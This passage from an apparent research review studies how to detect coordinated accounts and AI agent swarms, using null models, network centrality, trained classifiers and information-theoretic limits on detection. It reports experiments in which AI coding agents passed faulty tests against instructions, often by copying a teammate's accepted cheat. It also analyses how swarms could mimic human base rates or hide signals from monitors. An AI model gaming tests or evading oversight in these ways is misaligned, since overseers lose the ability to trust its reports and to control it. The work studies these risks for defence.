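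A high value means that some of the comparisons are probably not due to chance, but it doesn't show which ones. About ten of the 25 would have appeared by chance. So the result is a reason to investigate the agent, but it doesn't identify the agent's partners.

The basic test also assumes that the p-values are independent, but p-values from comparisons that all involve the same agent are not. If the agent wakes at a popular time, dozens of its p-values may be small for that reason alone. A simulation can account for this by shifting the agent's entire record in time and repeating all 1,000 comparisons. With only five signals, higher criticism is little better than adding the signals up.

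### Luceri and colleagues' merged network

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested merging signals on 49 million tweets from state-backed campaigns. The campaigns came from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the UAE (treated as one country). For comparison, the study used accounts that had posted with the same hashtags in the same periods.

The study built similarity networks from five traces and first tried edge filtering, the usual method, which flags accounts with an unusually strong tie to at least one other. It then ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account with ties to many well-connected accounts. The table below shows each method's average AUC. The centrality column averages the study's results for the six countries.

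| Trace | Edge filtering, earlier settings | Edge filtering, tuned | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retweeting the same users within seconds | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Retweeting the same posts | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| All five merged | Not reported | Not reported | 0.84 |

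The tuned settings are the ones that gave the best AUC on the labeled accounts, so an investigator without labels would probably do worse.

The merged network reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.52 to 0.72 for single traces, but most of that gain comes from centrality. Switching from tuned edge filtering to centrality raised the average AUC across the five traces from 0.65 to 0.75. Merging then improved on the best single trace by only 0.02. This fits Silva and colleagues' finding that the number of accounts an account resembles matters more than the number of ways it resembles them.

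Merging traces is mainly useful when an investigator does not know which one to use. In Cuba, the merged network scored slightly higher than any individual trace (0.97, compared with 0.96 for retweets). In Iran and Russia it tied with the best individual trace, and elsewhere it scored lower than the best one. For Egypt and the UAE it scored 0.70, while hashtag sequences alone scored 0.84.

The merged network also covered more of each campaign. For Iran's campaign, the single-trace networks each contained 22% to 64% of the accounts, and the merged network contained 87%. However, an account is in a network if it has at least one tie, and the merged network includes every tie from the other five, so its coverage could not have been lower than 64%. The study also does not report how many ordinary accounts the merged network included.

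The largest further gain came from training a classifier. Luceri and colleagues used random walks through the merged network to describe each account's position with 128 numbers, then trained a random forest on those numbers. This raised the AUC to about 0.95 (the paper reports both 0.94 and 0.95), with a precision of 0.96. The merged network also outperformed the single ones in this test, and removing any trace could reduce accuracy. Shared retweets contributed the most and fast retweets the least.

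A centrality ranking cannot show that nobody is coordinating, because every network has a most central account. Luceri and colleagues suggest flagging accounts with a centrality above 0.01, which gave a precision of over 99% in their data. But under the usual scaling, at least one account will exceed that value in any network of fewer than 10,000 accounts. Yi (2025), in *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations*, applied the same threshold to about 1.2 million English and Spanish tweets on the 2024 US election and treated the accounts above it as participants in influence campaigns, but had no labels to check this against.

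### What Twitter's labels can support

These scores all measure agreement with Twitter's labels, and Twitter never fully explained how it identified the campaigns. If its staff looked for accounts that shared the same links, then a detector based on shared links will do well partly because it repeats their method. Campaigns that Twitter missed are absent from the data, or their accounts may be counted as ordinary. Iannucci and colleagues found that the crudest null models, which treat almost any similarity in timing as suspicious, recovered the labeled campaigns best. They suggest that Twitter may mostly have caught accounts that were not trying to blend in.

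The dataset also included no more than 100 tweets from any ordinary account, so these accounts averaged 47 tweets each, compared with about 9,500 for the Cuban campaign's 503 accounts. In Silva and colleagues' null model, the typical similarity between two accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to more than 0.9 when each has used 500. Campaign accounts could therefore have been more central partly because the researchers had more of their tweets.

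Activity does not explain everything, since Silva and colleagues adjusted for it and still reached an AUC of 0.97 on the Cuban campaign. The Iranian result is more doubtful. Silva and colleagues scored 0.34 on a single Iranian campaign, while Luceri and colleagues scored 0.77 on Iranian data with the same numbers of accounts (209 campaign accounts and 16,885 ordinary ones). The two studies used different traces and filters, so activity may not be the reason for the gap.

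Some of those account numbers are probably wrong. Luceri and colleagues say they combined five Iranian campaigns, and one of the others had 2,519 accounts by itself. They also list 33 Venezuelan accounts with 9.5 million tweets, which would be about 288,000 tweets per account.

### Trained detectors and random test splits

More recent detectors combine more kinds of data and report higher accuracy. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile, its sequence of tweets, retweets and replies, and the scores that two AI-text detectors give its posts. One neural network processes the profile text, another processes the numerical data, and a third classifies the account based on both. TRACE-Bot judges accounts one at a time, so it detects bots that use language models but not coordination between them.

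Using its combined signals, TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of accounts in Fox8-23, a dataset with equal numbers of bots and human accounts, and 97.5% in BotSim-24, a simulated dataset. But combining signals didn't improve on profile data alone, which gave the same 98.5% on Fox8-23 and a higher 99.0% on BotSim-24. Retweets alone had also been enough to find what appears to be the Fox8-23 botnet.

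Profiles may work so well because of how the dataset was put together. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from four older collections, at least three of which date from 2017 to 2019, while the bots came from a 2023 study. Profile data include each account's creation date. A classifier could use such details to tell which collection an account came from, and so classify most accounts correctly without having learned anything about bots.

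A random split cannot reveal this, because any quirk of the older collections is present in every part. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the accounts to training, 20% to tuning and 20% to testing. The test set had 456 accounts, and the reported scores imply that TRACE-Bot misclassified seven of them, including four of the 228 humans, a false-positive rate of 1.8%. At that rate, if one account in 1,000 were a bot of this kind, only about 5% of flagged accounts would be bots.

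Other trained combinations have had mixed results. In the same study, BotMoE, which combines profile, text and network data, correctly classified 93% of accounts in Fox8-23 but only 66% in BotSim-24. CACL, which learns from a network with several kinds of links, classified 98% and 97% correctly on the same two datasets.

Random splits cause a related problem when testing detectors of coordinated groups. Luceri and colleagues divided their accounts into ten random parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. Members of the same campaign were therefore almost always in both the training and test sets, so the AUC of 0.95, like the results of Ariyarathne and colleagues, is weak evidence that the classifier can find a new campaign.

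Luceri and colleagues also ran a harder test, training the classifier on accounts active up to a given year and testing it on accounts that joined campaigns later. Precision was nearly perfect, and the F1 score exceeded 0.70 by 2017. At that precision, an F1 of 0.70 means the classifier detected a little over half of the new accounts. Even in this test, an account that joined in 2018 could belong to a campaign that was already in the training data in 2016.

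To estimate how well a detector would find a new group, researchers would have to withhold every account of one operator from training. They would also need ordinary accounts with equally long histories, collected in the same way over the same period as the coordinated ones. For AI agents, it would make sense to withhold a model and a harness as well, because a classifier that has only seen one operator's software may have learned to recognize that software.

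## Similar behavior without coordination

Combining signals can rule out chance, but independent accounts also behave alike when their behavior has a common cause, such as a news event or the same underlying model. Ignoring common causes makes evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose 80% of coordinated pairs of accounts show a particular similarity and 0.8% of pairs with nothing in common do, for a likelihood ratio of 100. If one in ten uncoordinated pairs has a common cause that produces the similarity half the time, the ratio falls to 14.

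### Fans and protesters who organize openly

Activists who agree to post at noon under the same hashtag will set off most of the detectors described so far. They post at the same time, share the same links and slogans, and often follow one another. Flagging them as coordinated is correct, but these signals don't show whether they are deceiving anyone.

*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) compared several communities' levels of coordination with the amount of propaganda they spread. The members of one small, extremely coordinated community turned out to be protesting activists. Another community had the second-lowest coordination, but its more coordinated members also spread more propaganda. Sincere campaigners use loaded language too, so this pattern does not prove malicious intent, although the study treats it as proof. Still, ranking the communities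 by coordination alone would have put the activists well above the group that worried the researchers.

Mannocci and colleagues point out that fans are harder to classify, because they may all act to support the same team or singer without having agreed to do so.

The most useful further evidence is who the group's members are and what they disclose. A public call to action before a burst of activity suggests open organizing, and long, varied account histories suggest separate people, but a patient operator can fake both. Platforms can also check whether accounts share devices or internet addresses, although people in the same household or campaign office also share these.

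### Strangers reacting to the same news

Breaking news makes strangers share the same posts and hashtags within minutes. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) examined the ten days on which its classifier most often mistook legitimate communities for state campaigns. On three of those days, a community was reacting to a specific event, and the retweet and hashtag networks were both very active.

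Accounts can post identical text in the same minute without coordinating. For example, they may all use IFTTT, a free service that automates tasks such as posting every new headline from a newspaper. In one comparison, *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) found that the text shared by a group of accounts using IFTTT appeared in three times as many tweets within a minute as text from the *New York Times* share button, and did so a day earlier. Such a tight burst suggests automation rather than readers clicking a button. But anyone can use IFTTT, so the burst doesn't show that the accounts have the same operator.

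If accounts overlap because they are reacting to the same news event, most of the overlap should disappear when investigators exclude the days around that event. But accounts that follow the same outlets will keep overlapping, so the better test is whether they also share material that those outlets never published. News coverage also can't easily explain why an account promoted a story before it was public.

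### Unrelated agents built on the same model

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

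Most of this similarity may come from the models answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original study's models and also ran newer models. The table combines results from both studies, which used the same embedding model.

| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
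| Different requests | 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 |
| Same request, different models | 0.71–0.82 |
| Same request, same model | About 0.8 |

When the requests were different, two answers from the same model were hardly more alike (0.111) than answers from two different models (0.109). By this measure, agents that run on different models but reply to the same post will look much more alike than agents that run on the same model but do different things.

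Models also converge on the same ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs they had identified as expressing different ideas. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 604 compared it to a river. People might do the same, since the metaphor is ancient. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them. So we don't know how much more alike agents are than people doing the same task, and detection on a platform with both would require that comparison.

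Models also often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose two agents both get the same five four-option questions wrong. All five of their answers would match 0.4% of the time if they chose among the wrong options at random, but 50% of the time if they had an 87% chance of matching on each question.

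*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection. The models might share an origin, but they were answering benchmark questions, so the match is not evidence of coordination.

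Similar reasoning can cause harm without coordination. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that share a limited resource. The risk of overload is predictable if each agent decides at random whether to use the resource, but agents that all reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice at the same time and overload it.

To test whether a shared model or task explains similar behavior, investigators need agents with different owners that run on the same model and do the same task. They should then look for overlap that neither the model nor the task would produce, such as an obscure link or a private code word.

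### Agents that copy one another

Imitation is a harder case, because one agent's action causes another's. People also copy each other online. After the 2020 US election, dozens of Twitter users posted that they were divorcing a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving away. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) reports that the accounts were not automated and the posts could have been a campaign or a prank.

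In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied imitation in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to report a task they could not complete. Cheating meant passing the faulty test, usually by returning the answer it required. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. The record often showed whether an automated check had accepted the code.

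Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teammates had produced these cheats themselves, so some of the difference could be because the problems they cheated on were easier to cheat on.

A later experiment removed this possibility by varying how many accepted cheats the record showed. When the record showed one accepted cheat instead of none, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 agents were even more affected, with 86% cheating instead of 9%, while the share for gpt-5.6-terra went up from 17% to 58%. The effect is large, but the 44% rate suggests that how often agents cheat without an example also depends heavily on the setup. In another experiment, a single sentence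 saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat with nothing to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating by the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. But a third of the submissions were for a second problem, on which no agent copied the planted cheat. If the 2% includes those submissions, part of the gap is due to the difference between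 the problems.

A detector would find the same unusual result spreading along the links between agents, but it might not find matching text, because every cheater in the first experiment wrote original code. Monitoring persuasive messages would not have helped much either, because about as many agents cheated when the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat (53 of 84) as when it said nothing (54 of 84).

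Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell imitation from a shared tendency to misbehave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that appear to have picked up bad behavior from a message board. But they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Logs of what each agent read and what it was doing beforehand would help separate the two explanations.

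### Does imitation count as coordination?

Mannocci and colleagues would include some imitation. They describe viral trends, in which many users observe and copy others, as coordination without orchestration.

A narrower definition, under which coordination requires a goal as well as dependence, seems more useful for detection. Vaid's agents don't meet it, because each could pass its own tests without the others cheating. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a clearer case of coordination. Two of its four agents each held half of a calculation, and all four could write to a shared store. Nobody told them that the store was shared or that they should collaborate, but agents on some models used it to coordinate. This was coordination even without an agreement, because each of the two agents had information the other needed.

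If agents are only copying an example in their shared record, there may be no operator or plan behind them, and removing the example may help more than looking for a ringleader.

### Null models that account for common causes

A conditional null model predicts how alike independent accounts would be if they had the same topic, active hours, AI model and exposure to news. Analysts can build one by shuffling actions among accounts that match on these conditions. Similarity that is still unusual compared with this model is better evidence of coordination than similarity alone.

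Suppose 60% of a story's shares come in its first hour. Two independent accounts that share the story have a 36% chance of both sharing it in that hour. A null model that spread the shares evenly over a day would put the chance at only 0.2%.

Iannucci and colleagues applied four null models for timing to the 26 Twitter campaigns, building a separate network for each kind of behavior:

| What the null model preserves | Networks in which detection should be easy |
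|---|---|
| The period when anyone used the behavior | 84% |
| Each account's own active period | 81% |
| Each account's usual hours | 54% |
| How quickly each post, link or hashtag spread | 36% |

Under the strictest model, half of the networks had no measurable signal. This model treats a surge of sharing as normal even if a campaign caused it. If only two accounts in the data share a link, once each, the model also gives them a p-value of 1, however close together they acted. A rare shared link, one of the best clues in a similarity network, would then not count as evidence of coordination.

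An unusually dense group of accounts is not necessarily a coordinated campaign. Under the model that preserves usual hours, the theory predicted that no test could detect the campaign in 51 networks. A search still found an unusually dense group in 47 of them, but only 15 of those groups included significantly more campaign accounts than a random group would.

Researchers have built similar null models for shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffles answers while preserving each model's biases, such as favoring an option for its position. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models' wrong answers to the same question to estimate how often two models would match. The same approach could work for agents if investigators know which model each agent uses.

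All of these methods assume that analysts have identified and measured the important common causes. Silva and colleagues, for example, account for activity and popularity but not for topic or time. Outsiders also rarely know what an account's owner read before posting. Each additional cause that analysts control for leaves fewer comparable accounts, which makes the estimates less certain.

### Matched groups and first movers

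Comparing a suspected group with similar groups can account for causes that nobody has modeled. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported that campaigns from thirteen states had worked together strategically. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, retested such claims using ordinary accounts for comparison. According to Iannucci and colleagues, the statistical evidence for coordination between states then disappeared.

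The comparison groups have to resemble the suspects in relevant ways. For example, an activist group should be compared with other activists rather than with random users, who have fewer friends and interests in common. The method also assumes that the comparison groups are not coordinated in the same hidden way.

When a behavior becomes popular, looking at who did it first can help detect coordination. If the same ten accounts are repeatedly the first to use new hashtags, the hashtags' later popularity can't explain why. This assumes that the record includes the earliest posts and that the accounts didn't get the idea elsewhere, such as from a newsletter or private chat. Enthusiasts may also be early every time without coordinating.

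### Changing what one agent sees

An operator that controls its agents can test for dependence directly by showing a randomly chosen agent a harmless invented code word and checking whether other agents start using it. No news event or shared model would make them invent the same word, so its appearance would show that information had passed between them. Platforms could run a similar test by hiding a post from a random half of suspected accounts. If those accounts promote the post as often as the other half, they probably learned about it elsewhere.

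Vaid's experiments show how precise such a test can be. When agents saw an accepted cheat, 96% copied it, but this fell to 68% when the record also noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In the shared-memory study, removing the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" reduced one model's coordination from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50.

Detecting small effects requires many trials. For example, detecting an increase from 5% to 15% with 80% power would take about 140 agents in each condition. The operator must also prevent the change from reaching other agents by another route, and the agents must not behave differently because they recognize a test.

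If changing what one agent sees affects the others, this shows that they depend on it, but not that they have a harmful goal, since ordinary teammates also react to one another. Coordinated agents may also show no response. In the simulated campaign whose members did not know their teammates, the agents coordinated through identical instructions, so changing what one agent saw might not have affected the others. To detect that kind of coordination, the operator would have to change the instructions. The operator should also avoid planting real misconduct as a test, since other agents may copy it.

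### Who gets flagged by mistake

Members of tightly knit communities are especially likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose 20 links each reach 1% of a platform's users but half of a small religious or immigrant community. Two random users would have an average of 0.002 of these links in common, while two community members would have five. Ordinary members would therefore look highly suspicious under a null model based on the whole platform.

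These false matches also connect the same people, so they form the kind of cluster that investigators use to tell true groups from scattered chance matches. One mistake could therefore remove a whole community. Mannocci and colleagues warn that people could deliberately use these tools to silence minorities.

Appeals can correct some mistakes. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms above a certain size to give reasons for suspending an account and to accept complaints for at least six months. These platforms also can't decide complaints by automated systems alone.

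An accusation of coordination is hard to appeal. Proving that you are a real person doesn't help, because real people coordinate too. You also can't see the records of the accounts you supposedly worked with. A platform could reveal which behavior matched and how much overlap it expected, but this would also help operators avoid detection. Nor can it believe everyone who complains, since Sybil operators appeal too, as they did on Renren.

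Platforms should at least review related appeals together. If one person shows that a local event explains the overlap, that finding should apply to everyone flagged on the same evidence, including those who never appealed.

### Should detectors flag coordination or only deception and harm?

Supporters of flagging coordination itself can point out that coordination is easier to observe than intent. Harm is also subjective: a boycott may look harmful to the company and justified to those who join it. Some measures of harm are available too late, such as the share of a group's accounts that the platform has suspended. And a covert campaign can mislead people about how popular an idea is without posting anything false.

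The opposing argument is that coordination is a normal part of public life. Malkamäki and colleagues think coordination is unlikely to be strategic misrepresentation when there are no other signs of distortion. Their example is users reacting to a divisive news event. Mannocci and colleagues found no studies focused on authentic, spontaneous and harmless coordination, so nobody knows how often detectors mistakenly flag it.

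On public platforms, a reasonable compromise is to look for coordination first and act only on separate evidence of deception or harm. Mannocci and colleagues make a similar distinction between detecting a group and characterizing it. But the second step needs evidence that wasn't used in the first. Researchers often treat dense connections as a sign of central organization, and if they also used density to flag the group, they are counting it twice.

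When a company monitors its own agents, any coordination it did not authorize may be worth investigating, so it has less reason to wait for signs of deception. It still has to look for harm separately, because agents can do serious damage without a common plan. For example, they can overload a shared system because they reason alike, or copy a teammate's cheat.

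## What matching human base rates can and cannot hide

A common cause can make uncoordinated accounts look coordinated. Mimicry, which means shaping an agent's behavior to match human base rates, could make coordinated agents look uncoordinated. The argument that it defeats detection is short:

1. Detectors look for departures from human behavior.
2. AI agents can learn human base rates, such as how often people post at night or share a link, and match them.
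3. A group of agents that does so therefore leaves nothing to detect.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 colleagues raise this concern in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They note that detection generally relies on accounts being too similar to be independent. Agents that vary their posting rhythms and use each community's slang could avoid the synchrony that older detectors flag. This is partly a forecast, since *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components of such swarms are emerging but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be widely deployed.

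Schroeder and colleagues still propose that platforms continuously scan live traffic for "statistically anomalous coordination patterns". They expect attackers to adapt, so they aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, not to stop all of them. Scanning would be pointless if the argument above were sound, but the argument's second premise is weak, because matching how often people do things is different from matching how people's actions relate to one another.

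### Rates and dependence

Suppose that people are active in 5% of hours, and that agents A and B both match this rate exactly. If they are independent, both will be active in 0.25% of hours (5% of 5%). Now suppose that in each hour B copies A with probability one half, and otherwise decides independently. B is still active in 5% of hours, but both agents are now active in about 2.6% of hours.

| | Independent | Half of B's activity follows A's |
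|---|---|---|
| Hours when A is active | 5% | 5% |
| Hours when B is active | 5% | 5% |
| Hours when both are active | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Shared hours expected in 30 days | 1.8 | 18.9 |

No detector can find anything here by looking only at how often each agent is active. Comparing the two agents gives strong evidence of coordination, because independent accounts would share 19 or more active hours in a month only about once in ten trillion cases.

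As with any timing signal, shared active hours would raise the overlap expected by chance.

Statisticians treat rates and dependence as separate problems. *Detecting a Path of Correlations in a Network* (2015) calls them "detection of means", where some observations have an unusual average, and "detection of correlations", where some observations are unusually correlated. Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2011), in *Detection of correlations*, study the second problem in a form that resembles perfect rate matching. Every member of a hidden group has exactly the same distribution as everyone else, but member *i*'s value is

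*X*ᵢ = √*ρ* *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) *U*ᵢ

Here *U* is a part that all members share, *U*ᵢ is private to each member, and *ρ* is the resulting correlation between any two members. For a coordinated group, *U* could be the plan, which nobody can see in a single member's behavior but which makes the members' behavior vary together.

Ariyarathne and colleagues found that genuine accounts neither repeat themselves very closely nor change drastically over time, while automated accounts often do one or the other. Even a single automated account that matches people's average rates could therefore still differ from genuine accounts by repeating itself too closely or changing too much.

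### The best possible detector

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the limit on detection for AI-written text, and the same mathematics applies to any record of behavior. Suppose that a record is equally likely to come from a coordinated group or from independent people, and that a detector knows exactly how probable every possible record is in each case. Its best strategy is to choose whichever explanation makes the observed record more probable. Its accuracy is then

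best accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible record. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no record could come from both.

For A and B, a single hour has four possible outcomes: both active, only A, only B, or neither. The probability of each outcome differs by 2.375 percentage points between the dependent and independent cases, so the total variation distance is 0.0475 and the best possible accuracy is 52.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. After 30 days, checking whether both were active in at least eight of the same hours would be right about 99.9% of the time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves more generally that if any difference remains between two distributions, the distance approaches 1 exponentially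 fast as independent samples accumulate.

Equal odds are unrealistic, since coordination is usually rare. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses a form of the bound that does not depend on prevalence, which implies that the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the false-positive rate is 1%, a detector can catch at most 21% of coordinated accounts. If one account in 1,000 is coordinated, at most about 2% of the accounts it flags would actually be coordinated. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), no detector's AUC can reach 0.7 when TV is 0.2.

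The argument for mimicry is therefore correct in one case, when the group's joint behavior has the same distribution as the joint behavior of independent people. The total variation distance (TV) is then zero, and neither more data nor a better algorithm will help detect the group. But this condition is much stronger than matching base rates, because the distributions must match for every pair and every larger combination of agents over the whole period of observation.

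It also restricts what the group can do. Agents that meet the condition cannot visibly respond to one another more than strangers would. If the plan requires 50 accounts to support a post within ten minutes, which independent people would almost never do, the group must abandon the plan or leave evidence. A plan that doesn't need such a pattern, like slowly making an opinion seem more common, is much more compatible with perfect imitation.

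People don't always act independently, either. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate genuine grassroots movements. The TV between such a swarm and independent people is large, but the TV between the swarm and real protesters is small. A detector could therefore find the coordination without being able to tell the swarm from a real movement.

The bound also applies only to a particular record of a group's behavior, so two groups that look identical in public posts may differ in login records. Schnell stresses that changing the observation changes the experiment, and that extra information can never make the best possible detector worse. Schnell also contrasts a finished text with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which the interrogator can choose each question after hearing the previous answer. An operator that changes what one of its agents sees and then watches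 the others is more like Turing's interrogator than like a reader of old posts.

### Adding up small deviations

A group whose rates are only slightly off can also be detected, even if its members act independently. Suppose ordinary people share a certain kind of link in 5% of their actions, and a group's agents do so in 5.5%. Over 200 actions, an agent would share about 11 such links and a person about 10. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. One agent's excess of half a percentage point is only about 0.3 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

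If investigators pool 100 such agents, they have 20,000 actions and a standard error of 0.15 points, so the same half-point excess is now 3.2 standard errors. The group shares about 1,100 links where 1,000 would be normal, and 100 independent people would reach that total by chance about six times in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that ordinary accounts vary independently. If a shared interest gave their totals a correlation of just 0.01, the standard error for 100 accounts would be about 1.4 times as large, and the excess would fall to 2.3 standard errors. Pooling therefore makes a good null model more important, because correlations too small to matter for one pair add up across thousands of pairs.

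### Searching for an unknown group

The figure of 3.2 standard errors is meaningful only if investigators chose the 100 accounts for a reason unrelated to those links. If they instead picked the 100 accounts that shared the most from a pool of 10,000 uncoordinated ones, selection alone would put that group more than 25 standard errors above average, so a coordinated group at 3.2 would not stand out.

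There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000, so some combinations will look extraordinary by chance, and the threshold has to be high enough to exclude them. But if another signal, such as unusual similarity in retweets, narrows the search to 1,000 candidate groups, only about 0.6 groups should exceed 3.2 standard errors by chance. A detector can therefore use one signal to select candidate groups and a second to test them, provided that the two signals are unrelated among uncoordinated accounts.

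The same problem arises for dependence. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that if investigators know which *k* accounts to check, detection becomes reliable when *ρ* × *k* is large, even with a single observation of each account. For example, the total for 100 accounts with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.1 has a standard deviation 3.3 times that of the total for 100 independent accounts.

If investigators don't know which accounts belong to the group and have only one observation per account, they can detect a group of *k* accounts only if *k*² is much larger than the total number of accounts or the correlation within the group is nearly perfect. Among 10,000 accounts, a group without near-perfect correlation would need well over 100 members to be detectable.

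More observations per account can make up for not knowing which accounts are coordinated. *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012) finds that even a weakly correlated pair can become detectable once the number of observations per account exceeds some multiple of the logarithm of the number of accounts. This is why a month of hourly records was enough to expose A and B.

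For larger groups, a near-optimal test would have to check every possible group of accounts. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ possible groups of ten among 10,000 accounts, and the researchers believe, but have not proved, that no computer could run this test in reasonable time. They also give faster tests that do nearly as well in some cases. These results all assume that the data are normally distributed and that accounts outside the group are independent, so they probably understate the difficulty on a real platform.

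### The square-root law

How much extra activity can a group hide? In the pooled example, suppose that investigators know the human rate is exactly 5% and ignore any excess below two standard errors. Over *n* actions, the largest excess they would ignore is

2 × √(*n* × 0.05 × 0.95)

Agents that took four times as many actions could hide only twice as many extra ones. The last column of the table assumes that investigators know the human rate only to within half a percentage point.

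| Actions pooled | Extra actions within two standard errors | Extra actions that half a point of uncertainty could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 62 | 100 |
| 2,000,000 | 616 | 10,000 |

If investigators judged 100 agents separately, using 200 actions from each, the agents could hide about six extra actions each, or 616 in total. Pooling the agents' actions reduces the total to 62.

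The result resembles a theorem about covert communication, the study of how to send a message without revealing that anyone is sending one. Bash and colleagues analyze a setting in which Alice transmits to Bob over a noisy radio channel while a warden, Willie, tries to detect whether she is transmitting. They prove that Alice can hide a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of the channel. If she tries to send more, then as *n* grows, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob cannot reliably read the message.

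This is because the evidence Willie gets from each use grows with the square of the signal's power. To keep the total evidence constant over *n* uses, Alice must reduce the power in proportion to 1/√*n*, and *n* uses at that power carry about √*n* bits. A similar law applies to hiding messages in images. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains that an image with four times as many elements can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection.

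By analogy, ordinary variation in human behavior plays the role for agents that noise plays in radio, but the theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) warn in *Reliable Deniable Communication* that square-root results are not universal, and later work has established several exceptions.

Matching base rates cannot hide an action that ordinary agents never take. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) shows that a sender who wants to stay hidden must never produce an output that could not occur when nothing is being sent, because a single instance would reveal the transmission. For example, if no ordinary agent in a company ever opens a certain file, one logged attempt shows that something unusual has happened.

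Wang and colleagues also show the opposite exception, which is more worrying for investigators. If a sender can exactly reproduce innocent behavior using a mixture of meaningful signals, the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to *n*. Human behavior includes many arbitrary choices, so some of it may meet this condition. A group could then exchange information through choices that look exactly like ordinary ones. The receivers would still have to act on that information, and their actions could reveal it.

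Uncertainty about the baseline has a similar effect. Che and colleagues find that if the noise level could lie anywhere in a known range, the amount that can be hidden again grows in proportion to *n*. The last column of the table shows the same pattern. An investigator who knows only that the human rate is between 5% and 5.5% cannot rule out an innocent explanation for a rate of 5.5%, no matter how many actions they pool.

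Secret timing helps a sender much less. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for a sender who picks one of *T* possible time slots, so that the warden has to search all of them. The secret choice multiplies the amount the sender can hide by roughly the square root of the logarithm of *T*. The paper's own analysis gives the warden every advantage, including the ability to subtract all the public activity it can predict. Halving the variance of the remaining noise then halves the hidden message. Investigators can do the equivalent with a null model that accounts for schedules and news events. A better null model leaves less unexplained variation in which a group can hide.

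### Are small effects enough?

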